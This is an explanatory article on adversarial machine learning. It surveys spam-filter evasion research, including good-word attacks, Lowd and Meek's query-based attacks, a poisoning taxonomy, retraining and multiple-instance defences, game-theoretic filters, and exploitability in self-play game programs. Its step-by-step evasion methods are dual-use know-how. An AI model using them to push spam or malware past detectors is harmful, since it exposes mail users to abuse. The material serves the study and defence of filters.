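# Adversarial learning in spam filtering and game playing, and what it has contributed to applied security

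## How spam filters and game-playing programs learn, and how opponents exploit them

Adversarial learning, or adversarial machine learning, is the study of learning systems that face an opponent. A learning system extracts a rule from examples or experience. A spam filter learns from mail that people have already sorted, and a game-playing program learns from games it has played. In most applications nobody gains when the rule fails, but in spam filtering and competitive games an opponent does, and can study the system and adapt to it. The opponent, who tries to make the system fail, is usually called the attacker, and whoever builds and maintains the system is called the defender.

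Most learning methods assume that the data a system learns from and the data it later judges come from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*. Ordinary changes in mail often break this assumption. For example, December mail mentions more parcels than June mail, and new products bring new words. Engineers call this drift, and regular retraining copes with much of it because the changes are not a response to the filter.

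Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods built for drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier (a system that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail). If a filter learns that "mortgage" marks spam, spammers respond by dropping the word. Retraining gives the filter a new rule, which spammers then avoid triggering. Accuracy on past mail is therefore a poor guide to future accuracy. A filter may miss only 1% of last month's spam, but a spammer who works out what that 1% has in common can send only spam of that kind.

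*Wild Patterns*, a 2018 paper by Biggio and Roli, describes how spammers and defenders adapted to each other over image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features.

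### The naive Bayes filter

Naive Bayes was a standard method in the first spam filters that learned from examples. During training, the filter counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word. If "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its presence favours spam by 10 to 1. The logarithm of that ratio is the word's log-odds weight, here ln 10, or about +2.3. Words more common in legitimate mail get negative weights. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold:

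log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right accounts for the proportion of mail that is spam, and is zero when that proportion is half. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another once the class is known. That assumption is false, since "free" and "prize" tend to appear together, but the method works surprisingly well.

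Take the message "Claim free prize Tuesday", with invented weights and equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. (The full model also gives a weight to each word's absence, which the example ignores.)

| Word | Odds, spam to legitimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| claim | 5 to 1 | +1.6 |
| free | 10 to 1 | +2.3 |
| prize | 20 to 1 | +3.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 to 5 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 200 to 1 | +5.3 |

Odds of 200 to 1 mean a probability of about 99.5% that the message is spam. Whether the filter should block it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

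A false negative, spam that the filter marks as legitimate, wastes a second of the reader's time and irritates them, while a false positive, legitimate mail that the filter marks as spam, may make them miss a job offer without ever learning of it. Graham (2002), a programmer who had built his own filter, judged in his essay *A Plan for Spam* that false positives were an order of magnitude worse for most users. He added that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking what it caught.

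Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) quantified this in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as passing a spam, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ to 1, that is, when the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). They proposed λ = 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks. For a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they proposed λ = 9, or even λ = 1 if the recipient does not mind the sender's extra work. In log-odds, the three thresholds are 6.9, 2.2 and 0. The example message, at 5.3, gets through the deleting filter but is blocked at the other two thresholds.

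The caution that protects legitimate mail therefore also makes evasion easier. If the spammer adds "meeting" (−2.3) and "agenda" (−1.6), the sum falls to 1.4 and the message also passes at λ = 9, with its sales pitch unchanged. This is called a good-word attack, which the next section covers.

An early spam filter performed well in trials, though none of them involved a spammer who was trying to beat it. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained a naive Bayes filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones, with a 99.9% probability threshold for classifying a message as spam. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the spam, and 97.1% of what it blocked was spam. Adding hand-picked phrases and features such as the sender's type of domain raised these figures to 98.3% and 100%. In a further trial on a year of one user's mail,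 the figures were 80% and 92.3%.

Graham thought that even spammers who knew exactly how his filter worked would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail to get past it, which would leave little room for a sales pitch. But his essay describes a spam that got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other words from his work as a programmer. He took some comfort in knowing that few other people's filters would have let it through.

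### Games, best responses and exploitability

Game-playing programs usually learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries moves, receives a reward for winning, and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to a reward. In self-play, it practises against copies or past versions of itself. Researchers use terms from game theory to describe how such a program fares against an opponent who studies it, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple way to explain them.

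Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock would gain nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent.

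A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Every strategy averages zero against a player who does this. Zero is also the value of the game, the average payoff when both players play perfectly. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. For the rock-heavy player that is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

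The equilibrium player cannot lose on average, but it also wins nothing from the rock-heavy player. The paper player wins an average of 0.25 per game against the rock-heavy player until that opponent notices and switches to scissors, and then paper loses every game. The paper player's exploitability is therefore 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player.

The order of moves matters too. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the follower responds after seeing the commitment. As *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) explains, the follower sees the leader's probabilities, whereas a chess player sees the actual move. A leader who announces "always rock" loses every game. One who announces the rock-heavy mixture loses 0.25 per game on average, and one who announces equal thirds loses nothing on average, because the follower cannot exploit that mixture. *Stackelberg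 Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the spam filter as the leader and the spammer as the follower. This order is realistic, because the filter is in place before the spammer writes. Assuming that the spammer can see the whole filter is pessimistic, because mail providers do not publish their filters.

Rock-paper-scissors is also the textbook case of non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Self-play can fail in such games. If a program always plays rock, training against it produces paper, training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play implicitly assumes that a version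 which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. They also note that a strategy which looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better strategy.

How much of this applies to a given game depends partly on what the players can see. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole position. In poker, where cards are hidden, self-play can cycle instead of converging and leave strategies that are easy to exploit. The guarantee is weaker in practice, since even superhuman Go programs trained by self-play have lost to opponents trained only to beat them.

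Match results can hide such weaknesses. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would earn identical ratings in a round-robin tournament, though each loses every game to one of the others. Exploitability exposes the problem but is a coarse measure. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. An exact best response is also infeasible to compute in a game like Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. The paper instead proposes holding the program fixed, training a second program to beat it, and measuring how much training that takes. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a failed search for a weakness does not prove that none exists.

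### A taxonomy of attacks

By the mid-2000s, researchers had described many attacks on learning systems but had no common way to compare them. Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley introduced a framework that sorts attacks along three axes, first in 2006 and more fully in 2010.

Influence is the attacker's access to training. A causative attack changes the data from which the system learns, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished system. The later names are poisoning attack and, for attacks that change an input so that the trained system misjudges it, evasion attack. The second axis is the security violation: integrity attacks get harmful items through as false negatives, and availability attacks make the system unusable, usually through false positives. Specificity, the third, runs from targeted attacks on one particular message or person to indiscriminate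 attacks, for which a wide class of errors will do. Two options on each axis give eight classes, all with examples in mail:

| Attack | Method | Targeted form | Indiscriminate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Send harmless mail that contains the words of a coming spam, so that the filter learns to trust them | Prepare the way for one particular spam | Prepare the way for any of many variants |
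| Causative, availability | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to distrust them | Block one expected message, such as a rival's offer | Block much of the victim's legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Misspell telltale words or add innocent ones | Get one chosen spam through | Try many spams and send whichever passes |
| Exploratory, availability | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and complaints bury real mail | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any inboxes in an organisation |

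Barreno and colleagues illustrate the first row with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present treats the two messages as identical. If the defender trains the filter on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may then let the sales pitch through.

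The last row is the weakest part of the scheme. The flood of bounces hardly affects the learned filter, and Barreno and colleagues concede that such attacks on learning components are uncommon, probably because an attacker who only wants to cause disruption has easier ways. Most of the real activity was in the third row. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks. They add that a spammer might want false positives because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off, and then sees all the spam.

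Huang and colleagues added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to learn something confidential. One example is model extraction, in which the attacker queries a system and trains a copy on its answers. Attackers often do this to prepare for an evasion attack, since they can test their inputs on the copy first.

The axes also describe a game in which the defender chooses a learning method and the attacker chooses how to alter the data. The resulting errors determine how well each side does. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two determine which errors count. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, because they prefer to overestimate opponents. They warn that defences reduce performance even when nobody attacks, because methods built for the worst case generally do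 less well on average.

### How the field began

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. Researchers at Berkeley published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2006, and a workshop dedicated to the field followed in 2007.

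Many later papers date the start of adversarial learning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture, almost invisible to a person, could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli object that image researchers later rediscovered several things that spam and malware researchers already knew. One was that an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to prepare attacks on a system whose internals are hidden. Biggio's group published this method in 2013, and a few years later researchers used the same idea to break defensive distillation, a well-known protection for image networks. Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the system on examples of attacks, resembles the retraining on simulated attacks that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004. Biggio and Roli are partly defending the priority of their own work, but the publication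 dates support them.

The two groups started from different questions. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's output. A spammer has no reason to keep changes small as long as the message can still sell the product. Biggio and Roli therefore argue that security tests should use the strongest attack the situation allows.

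Detectors of malicious PDF files provide a warning example. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear classifier, one whose score, unlike that of naive Bayes, is not a simple sum of weights. They suspected that the nonlinearity itself protected the classifier. Biggio's group then designed an attack on nonlinear classifiers that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. The attack worked, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

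## Good-word attacks on statistical spam filters

At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning filter to find words that get spam past another. He attacked POPFile, a naive Bayes filter he had written. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that he first padded a short spam with random words, but only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. He then sent 10,000 padded spams to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when a mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to it. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile.

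Paul Graham argued in December 2002 that good words were out of spammers' reach, because the most useful ones, such as friends' names or terms from work, differ from person to person. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he added that spammers had only two ways past a Bayesian filter, adding good words or using fewer bad ones, and that neither was working so far.

Graham-Cumming's attack found one person's good words, but it took 10,000 messages, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load the remote images, or web bugs, it relies on. Spammers already harvested addresses from web pages, and a member of a Python mailing list suggested that they could find good words more easily by harvesting the surrounding text too. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this and that it worked less well than the web bugs, although about 40% of the uncommon words near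 his address were "pure ham" ("ham" is filter writers' slang for legitimate mail). According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), a spammer can also use words that are likely to be good for most people instead of personal ones.

Tests of guessed words gave mixed results. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to a very short spam for a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions at each length. They drew the words from a dictionary or a list of common English words, and tested two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every version, and common words increased its confidence that the message was spam. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words it labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure, and with 100 it passed 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words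 were less effective, but 400 of them still got 858 versions through. Training SpamBayes on the original spam barely helped, since 100 common words still got 735 versions through and 200 got all of them through.

This test used only one spam message. Critics also objected that the messages had minimal headers, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. Dictionary words worked against SpamBayes, which contradicts Graham-Cumming's result with POPFile. Wittel and Wu could only suggest that the training mail or the scoring methods differed.

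### Attacks on filters trained on Hotmail messages

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a much larger study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. Each filter served all users, which matters for Graham's argument because a word list that works on one account behind a shared filter should work on the others too.

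Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which for this task is the same as logistic regression. Both filters add up word weights, but naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own counts, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to give 10% false positives. This rate is high, but some of the false positives came from users' labelling mistakes, and the filters were more vulnerable at 5%. At 10%, maximum entropy had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes.

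Lowd and Meek made the two sets of weights comparable by rescaling them so that the median spam each filter caught scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words average −0.01, the attacker needs 100 of them. The word counts below are estimated this way.

In a passive attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words, the simplest guess, made a message look more like spam on average. By 2004 most mail was spam, and many spams already contained random words, so a random word had become weak evidence of spam. Words that are frequent in news articles, general English or newsgroup posts did help, but an attacker would need between 845 and 2,110 of them, far more text than the typical sales pitch.

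What worked was a frequency-ratio attack, which ranks words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in a public archive of recent spam. Naive Bayes computes its weights in nearly the same way, so the attacker is in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public data. The number of words needed to pass half the blocked spam depended on the source of the English:

| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
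|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Newsgroup posts | 257 | 149 |

The fewest added words needed to beat the two filters were 112 and 149. These results came from different word sources, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. An attacker who did not know which filter was in use would need to add about 256 words to be reasonably sure of beating either.

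An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. These active attacks start from one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker removes from the legitimate message the words that the spam lacks, then adds the words that only the spam contains, one word at a time, testing each version until the filter blocks one. The last two versions differ by one word, and one is barely legitimate while the other is barely spam.

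The attacker then adds a dictionary word to the barely-spam message. If the filter now passes the message, the word is good. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack repeats this test through the dictionary until it has as many good words as the attacker wants. Their Best-N attack looks for the strongest good words. It first finds bad words by checking which words turn the barely legitimate message into spam. It then adds a bad word to the barely-spam message, so that only a good word that outweighs the bad one will get the message through. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list.

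The table gives the words needed to pass half the blocked spam, with the number of test messages in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (best source) | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

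The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but much easier to attack actively. The average negative weight was about −0.023 in both filters, but the most negative weight was −0.63 in maximum entropy and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. A weight of −0.63 is nearly two thirds of what it takes to get the median spam past the filter. Because maximum entropy fits its weights together, it can put a lot of weight on a few features that separate the training mail well. This helps accuracy until an attacker finds those features. An attacker who only guesses will mostly miss them, which is probably why maximum entropy held up better against most of the passive lists.

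Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by training a maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. That would raise the nine words to between 14 and 18, still well below the 29 for naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy when nobody was attacking.

Graham-Cumming thought that defenders could defeat active attacks "trivially" by denying spammers feedback such as bounce messages and web bugs. This seems right for a filter on one person's computer. However, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that spammers can open their own account at a public mail service and look in the inbox.

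### How many queries an attacker needs

The word lists above work on many spams at once. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a related problem: getting one particular message past a filter with as few changes as possible. The attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, the version with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i (for example, 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if not), and aᵢ is the cost of changing it. Removing the product's name would presumably have a higher cost than removing most other words. The minimal cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter lets through, and a near-minimal attack always finds a message whose cost is within a fixed factor of that minimum.

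The attacker must also do this with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of test messages grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the filter. Trying every combination of 20 words takes about a million queries, and with 40 words it takes about a trillion. If the number of queries grew with the square of the number of words, the attacker would need on the order of 400 queries for 20 words and 1,600 for 40.

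Lowd and Meek proved that such attacks exist against linear classifiers, the family that includes naive Bayes and maximum entropy. How close the attacker can get to the minimum depends on the features:

- If the features are continuous, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε above zero. The attack estimates each weight by varying one feature at a time, and then changes only the feature that offers the most weight for its cost.
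- If the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, the guarantee is a factor of two, and it holds only when all changes cost the same.

The attack on yes-or-no features starts from a legitimate message and works back towards the ideal spam. It undoes a change from the ideal spam, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter still passes the result. When it stops, the message has at most twice as many changes as the solution with the fewest. If it had more, some change in that solution would lower the spam score by more than two of the message's changes combined, so the attack could still replace those two with that one.

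An attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter to evade it with little effort. Lowd and Meek show that with yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for reconstructing the filter is known.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on the Hotmail filters, counting each word added or disguised as one change. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack on naive Bayes made 23 changes and took 261,000 queries, compared with 10 changes and 119,000 queries for maximum entropy. More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the median queries to 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but required a few more changes. These figures exclude the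 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attack never found a pair of messages at the boundary. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually get around this by starting from different messages.

The result doesn't extend to every classifier. If a filter passed exactly two messages, an attacker who knew one of them could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers in which either the blocked or the permitted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Their method searches directly for a message that passes and is close to the one the attacker wants to send. In the linear case, one version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method. However, it assumes that the filter does not change during the search.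 Lowd and Meek had asked whether knowledge of the current filter would help against one that is frequently retrained.

### Retraining, and attacks on the retrained filter

Lowd and Meek found only retraining effective as a defence. They considered detecting messages that contain a list of unrelated words, but an attacker can replace the list with real paragraphs rich in the same words, and today can also hide the text from the reader. They also considered randomising the filter's answers, but an attacker can average out the noise with more queries. They doubted the game model of Dalvi and colleagues, in which the attacker is unaware of the defender's adjustments.

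For the retraining experiment, they split the 10,000 test messages in half. To each spam in the first half they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words until it got past the filter, or gave up after 100 words and used the original. They added these messages to the training data, duplicated them to give them more weight, and retrained the filters. Then they attacked the spam in the second half.

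Before retraining, adding the First-N words to spam reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and adding the Best-N words reduced it by 87%. For maximum entropy, both reductions exceeded 99%. After retraining on examples of the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much of it as they had originally blocked of unpadded spam, and they did no worse on unpadded spam.

But Lowd and Meek used the same word lists to attack the filter before and after retraining. They describe no new search for good words against the retrained filter, which is what a spammer would try next. If the retrained filter is as easy to search as the original, a new First-N list takes a few thousand queries, and the defender has to retrain again. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They also chose the number of duplicates that worked best on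 the test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. They report only the effect on blocked spam, so the effect on false positives is unclear. Graham-Cumming overstated the finding when he wrote that retraining was effective against all the attack types, since the experiment covered only the active ones.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found a similar benefit when they added just 10 good words to half of the training spam. Logistic regression's recall (the share of spam it catches) under a 500-word attack rose by 32%. With 30 words or more, good words in a test message started to count as evidence of spam. They warned of the same limitation, that this works only if new attacks reuse the words from old ones. In their own tests, the words added to the training spam and the words used in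 the attacks came from one list.

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) train a filter, simulate the attacker's best response to it for every spam in the training set, add the results to the training data and train again. They stop when the training data already contains all the attacks on the latest filter, which typically took 5 to 20 rounds. The training loss then includes the attacks on the final filter, so it is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any filter of that type could achieve on the training mail against that attacker. On a set of Enron emails with 30 features, the method did nearly as well as a much slower one that optimises against the attacker directly.

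The guarantee applies only to the simulated attacker, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real one may find better evasions. Attackers can pad Android malware much as spammers pad mail, and results from malware detection suggest that detectors can be much less robust to attacks unlike those used in retraining. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a detector retrained on attacks that altered programs' permission requests reached 81% robustness against such attacks. Detectors retrained on attacks that altered only the numerical features reached 51% and 63% against the permission attacks, and one of them was less robust than before retraining.

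### Scoring parts of a message separately

Good-word attacks work because a linear filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message, so enough good words can cancel any number of bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues instead split each message into parts and treated it as spam if at least one part was spam. This approach, called multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research, where a molecule counts as active if any one of its shapes binds to the target.

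Their filter scores each part with logistic regression and multiplies the probabilities that the parts are legitimate:

P(message is legitimate) = Π P(part j is legitimate)

If a message has three parts, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95 of being legitimate, their product is 0.043, so the filter calculates a spam probability of about 96%. If the attacker adds good words to the third part until its probability reaches 1, the product rises only to 0.045, because it can't exceed the first part's 0.05.

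This defence depends on separating the padding from the sales pitch. The simplest method, split-half, cuts the message in the middle, on the assumption that spammers put their good words at the beginning or the end. Split-term sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-like groups, according to how often each occurred in spam and legitimate training mail, so their position makes no difference.

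Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 messages from a public collection, always training on one period and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the test spam, and set each filter so that 90% of what it blocked was spam. Recall changed as follows:

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
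| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam carried good words, so a recall of 0.500 is consistent with nearly all of the padded messages getting through. Split-term lost very little recall. Two other ways of splitting, which compared the message with the average spam and the average legitimate message, saw recall fall to 0.607 and 0.565. Split-term is less accurate when nobody attacks, however. It missed 3.7% of unpadded spam, against 1.4% for ordinary logistic regression.

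Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that ignored good words by discarding all but the spam-like part of each message. The filter was immune to the attack, but its recall never rose above 0.757. Good words help distinguish legitimate mail from spam, and a filter that discards them loses that information on every message.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tried two stronger attacks. In the first, against split-half, they scattered the good words through the message instead of appending them at the end, placing three before and three after every six words of the original. Recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506. In the second, the attacker had perfect knowledge of the training data and the filter's features, and added every good word the filter used to every spam. Split-term's recall dropped to 0.743, and more than a fifth of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Logistic regression caught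 under 6% of the spam. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though they thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know that much.

They did not test misspelled or disguised words, which they treated as a separate problem. This is a significant omission for split-term, because its protection depends on recognising the spam-like words in a message. A spammer who disguises those words is using the other of Graham's two ways past a filter.

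## Spam filtering modelled as a game between filter and spammer

A defender who relies on retraining can respond only after the spammer attacks. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues tried to calculate the spammer's next move and build the response into the filter in advance. They modelled a game in which each side has utilities (numbers for how much a player values each outcome), then worked out the spammer's best attack on a naive Bayes filter and the defender's best reply to that attack.

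### Utilities and costs

In their experiments, the defender gained 1 for every correct decision, lost 1 for every spam that got through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for every blocked legitimate message. The defender wants the filter C with the highest expected utility:

U(defender) = Σ P(x, y) · [u(C(A(x)), y) − V]

Here x is the message as first written, y is its true class, and A(x) is the version that arrives after any tampering. The formula averages the value of the filter's decisions over all mail and subtracts V, the cost of measuring the features the filter uses. V matters in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more feature can take many staff, but for spam it is close to zero.

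The spammer chooses the changes A to maximise a similar sum:

U(spammer) = Σ P(x, y) · [v(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The value v is 20 for each spam delivered and 0 otherwise, and W is the total cost of the changes. Dalvi and colleagues tried three kinds of change. The spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at a cost of 1 each. Since a delivered spam is worth 20, the spammer gains nothing by adding more than 20 words or 200 characters. If a message needs more than that, the spammer sends it unchanged. Legitimate senders don't change their messages.

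Both players know all of these numbers. The spammer also knows every weight in the filter, but believes it is an ordinary naive Bayes filter, built without considering that spammers would try to evade it.

### The spammer's cheapest disguise

With a false-positive penalty of 10, blocking pays when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, which is 1.7 in log-odds. The spammer has to bring a blocked message down to that threshold. If the message is above it by an amount called the gap, the problem is:

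minimise Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap

Each δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 if not, Wᵢ is the cost of that change, and gᵢ is how much it lowers the log-odds. The spammer wants the set of changes with the lowest total cost that lowers the log-odds enough for the message to pass the filter. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

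Take the earlier example, "Claim free prize Tuesday", which scores 5.3 and so has a gap of 3.6. Suppose the spammer pays by the character and has three good words to choose from: "Hi" (lowers the score by 0.7, costs 0.2), "meeting" (2.3, costs 0.7) and "agenda" (1.6, costs 0.6). No single word is enough, which leaves four combinations:

| Words added | Fall in log-odds | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
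| Hi, agenda | 2.3 | 0.8 | blocked |
| Hi, meeting | 3.0 | 0.9 | blocked |
| meeting, agenda | 3.9 | 1.3 | passes |
| all three | 4.6 | 1.5 | passes |

The disguise with the lowest total cost is "meeting" and "agenda". A spammer who always chose the word that lowered the score most per unit of cost would miss it. That spammer would add "Hi" first and "meeting" second, but together they do not lower the score enough, and adding "agenda" brings the total cost to 1.5.

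With thousands of words, there are too many combinations to list, and the general problem is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues simplify it by rounding the log-odds to whole steps. Their program finds the changes that take the least effort to lower the score by one step, two steps and so on. It does this using only the first word, then the first two words, and so on, reusing the earlier answers each time. If every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer can start with the words that lower the score most.

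### The filter's reply

The defender knows the spammer's method, so for any message x′ that arrives, the defender can work out which original spams the spammer would have turned into it. The probability of receiving x′ from a spammer is the sum of the probabilities of those originals:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because it already passed the filter or because no disguise was worth making. The probability of x′ as legitimate mail does not change. The filter then compares the two probabilities, weighted by the utilities, as before.

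Suppose that "meeting" occurs in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, and "agenda" in 2% and 10%, which gives the weights used above. A spam with this sales pitch might contain neither word, one or both. In each case the smallest change that works is to add whichever is missing, so every such spam now arrives with both words. About 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of legitimate messages would contain both. Together, the two words used to lower the odds of spam from 200 to 1 to 4 to 1, but now they raise the odds to 200/0.02, or 10,000 to 1.

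Summing over all possible originals takes too long for real messages, so the program sums over only those that differ from x′ by one change. This shortcut underestimates the probability of spam, but it worked well in practice. In the example, it gives odds of about 400 to 1, still far above the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to the same list. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the results were:

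| Spammer's changes | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: false positives | Adjusted filter: spam missed | Adjusted filter: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, paid by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past naive Bayes, but the adjusted filter reversed the whole effect. Substituting synonyms hurt naive Bayes less, but the adjusted filter recovered less of the loss.

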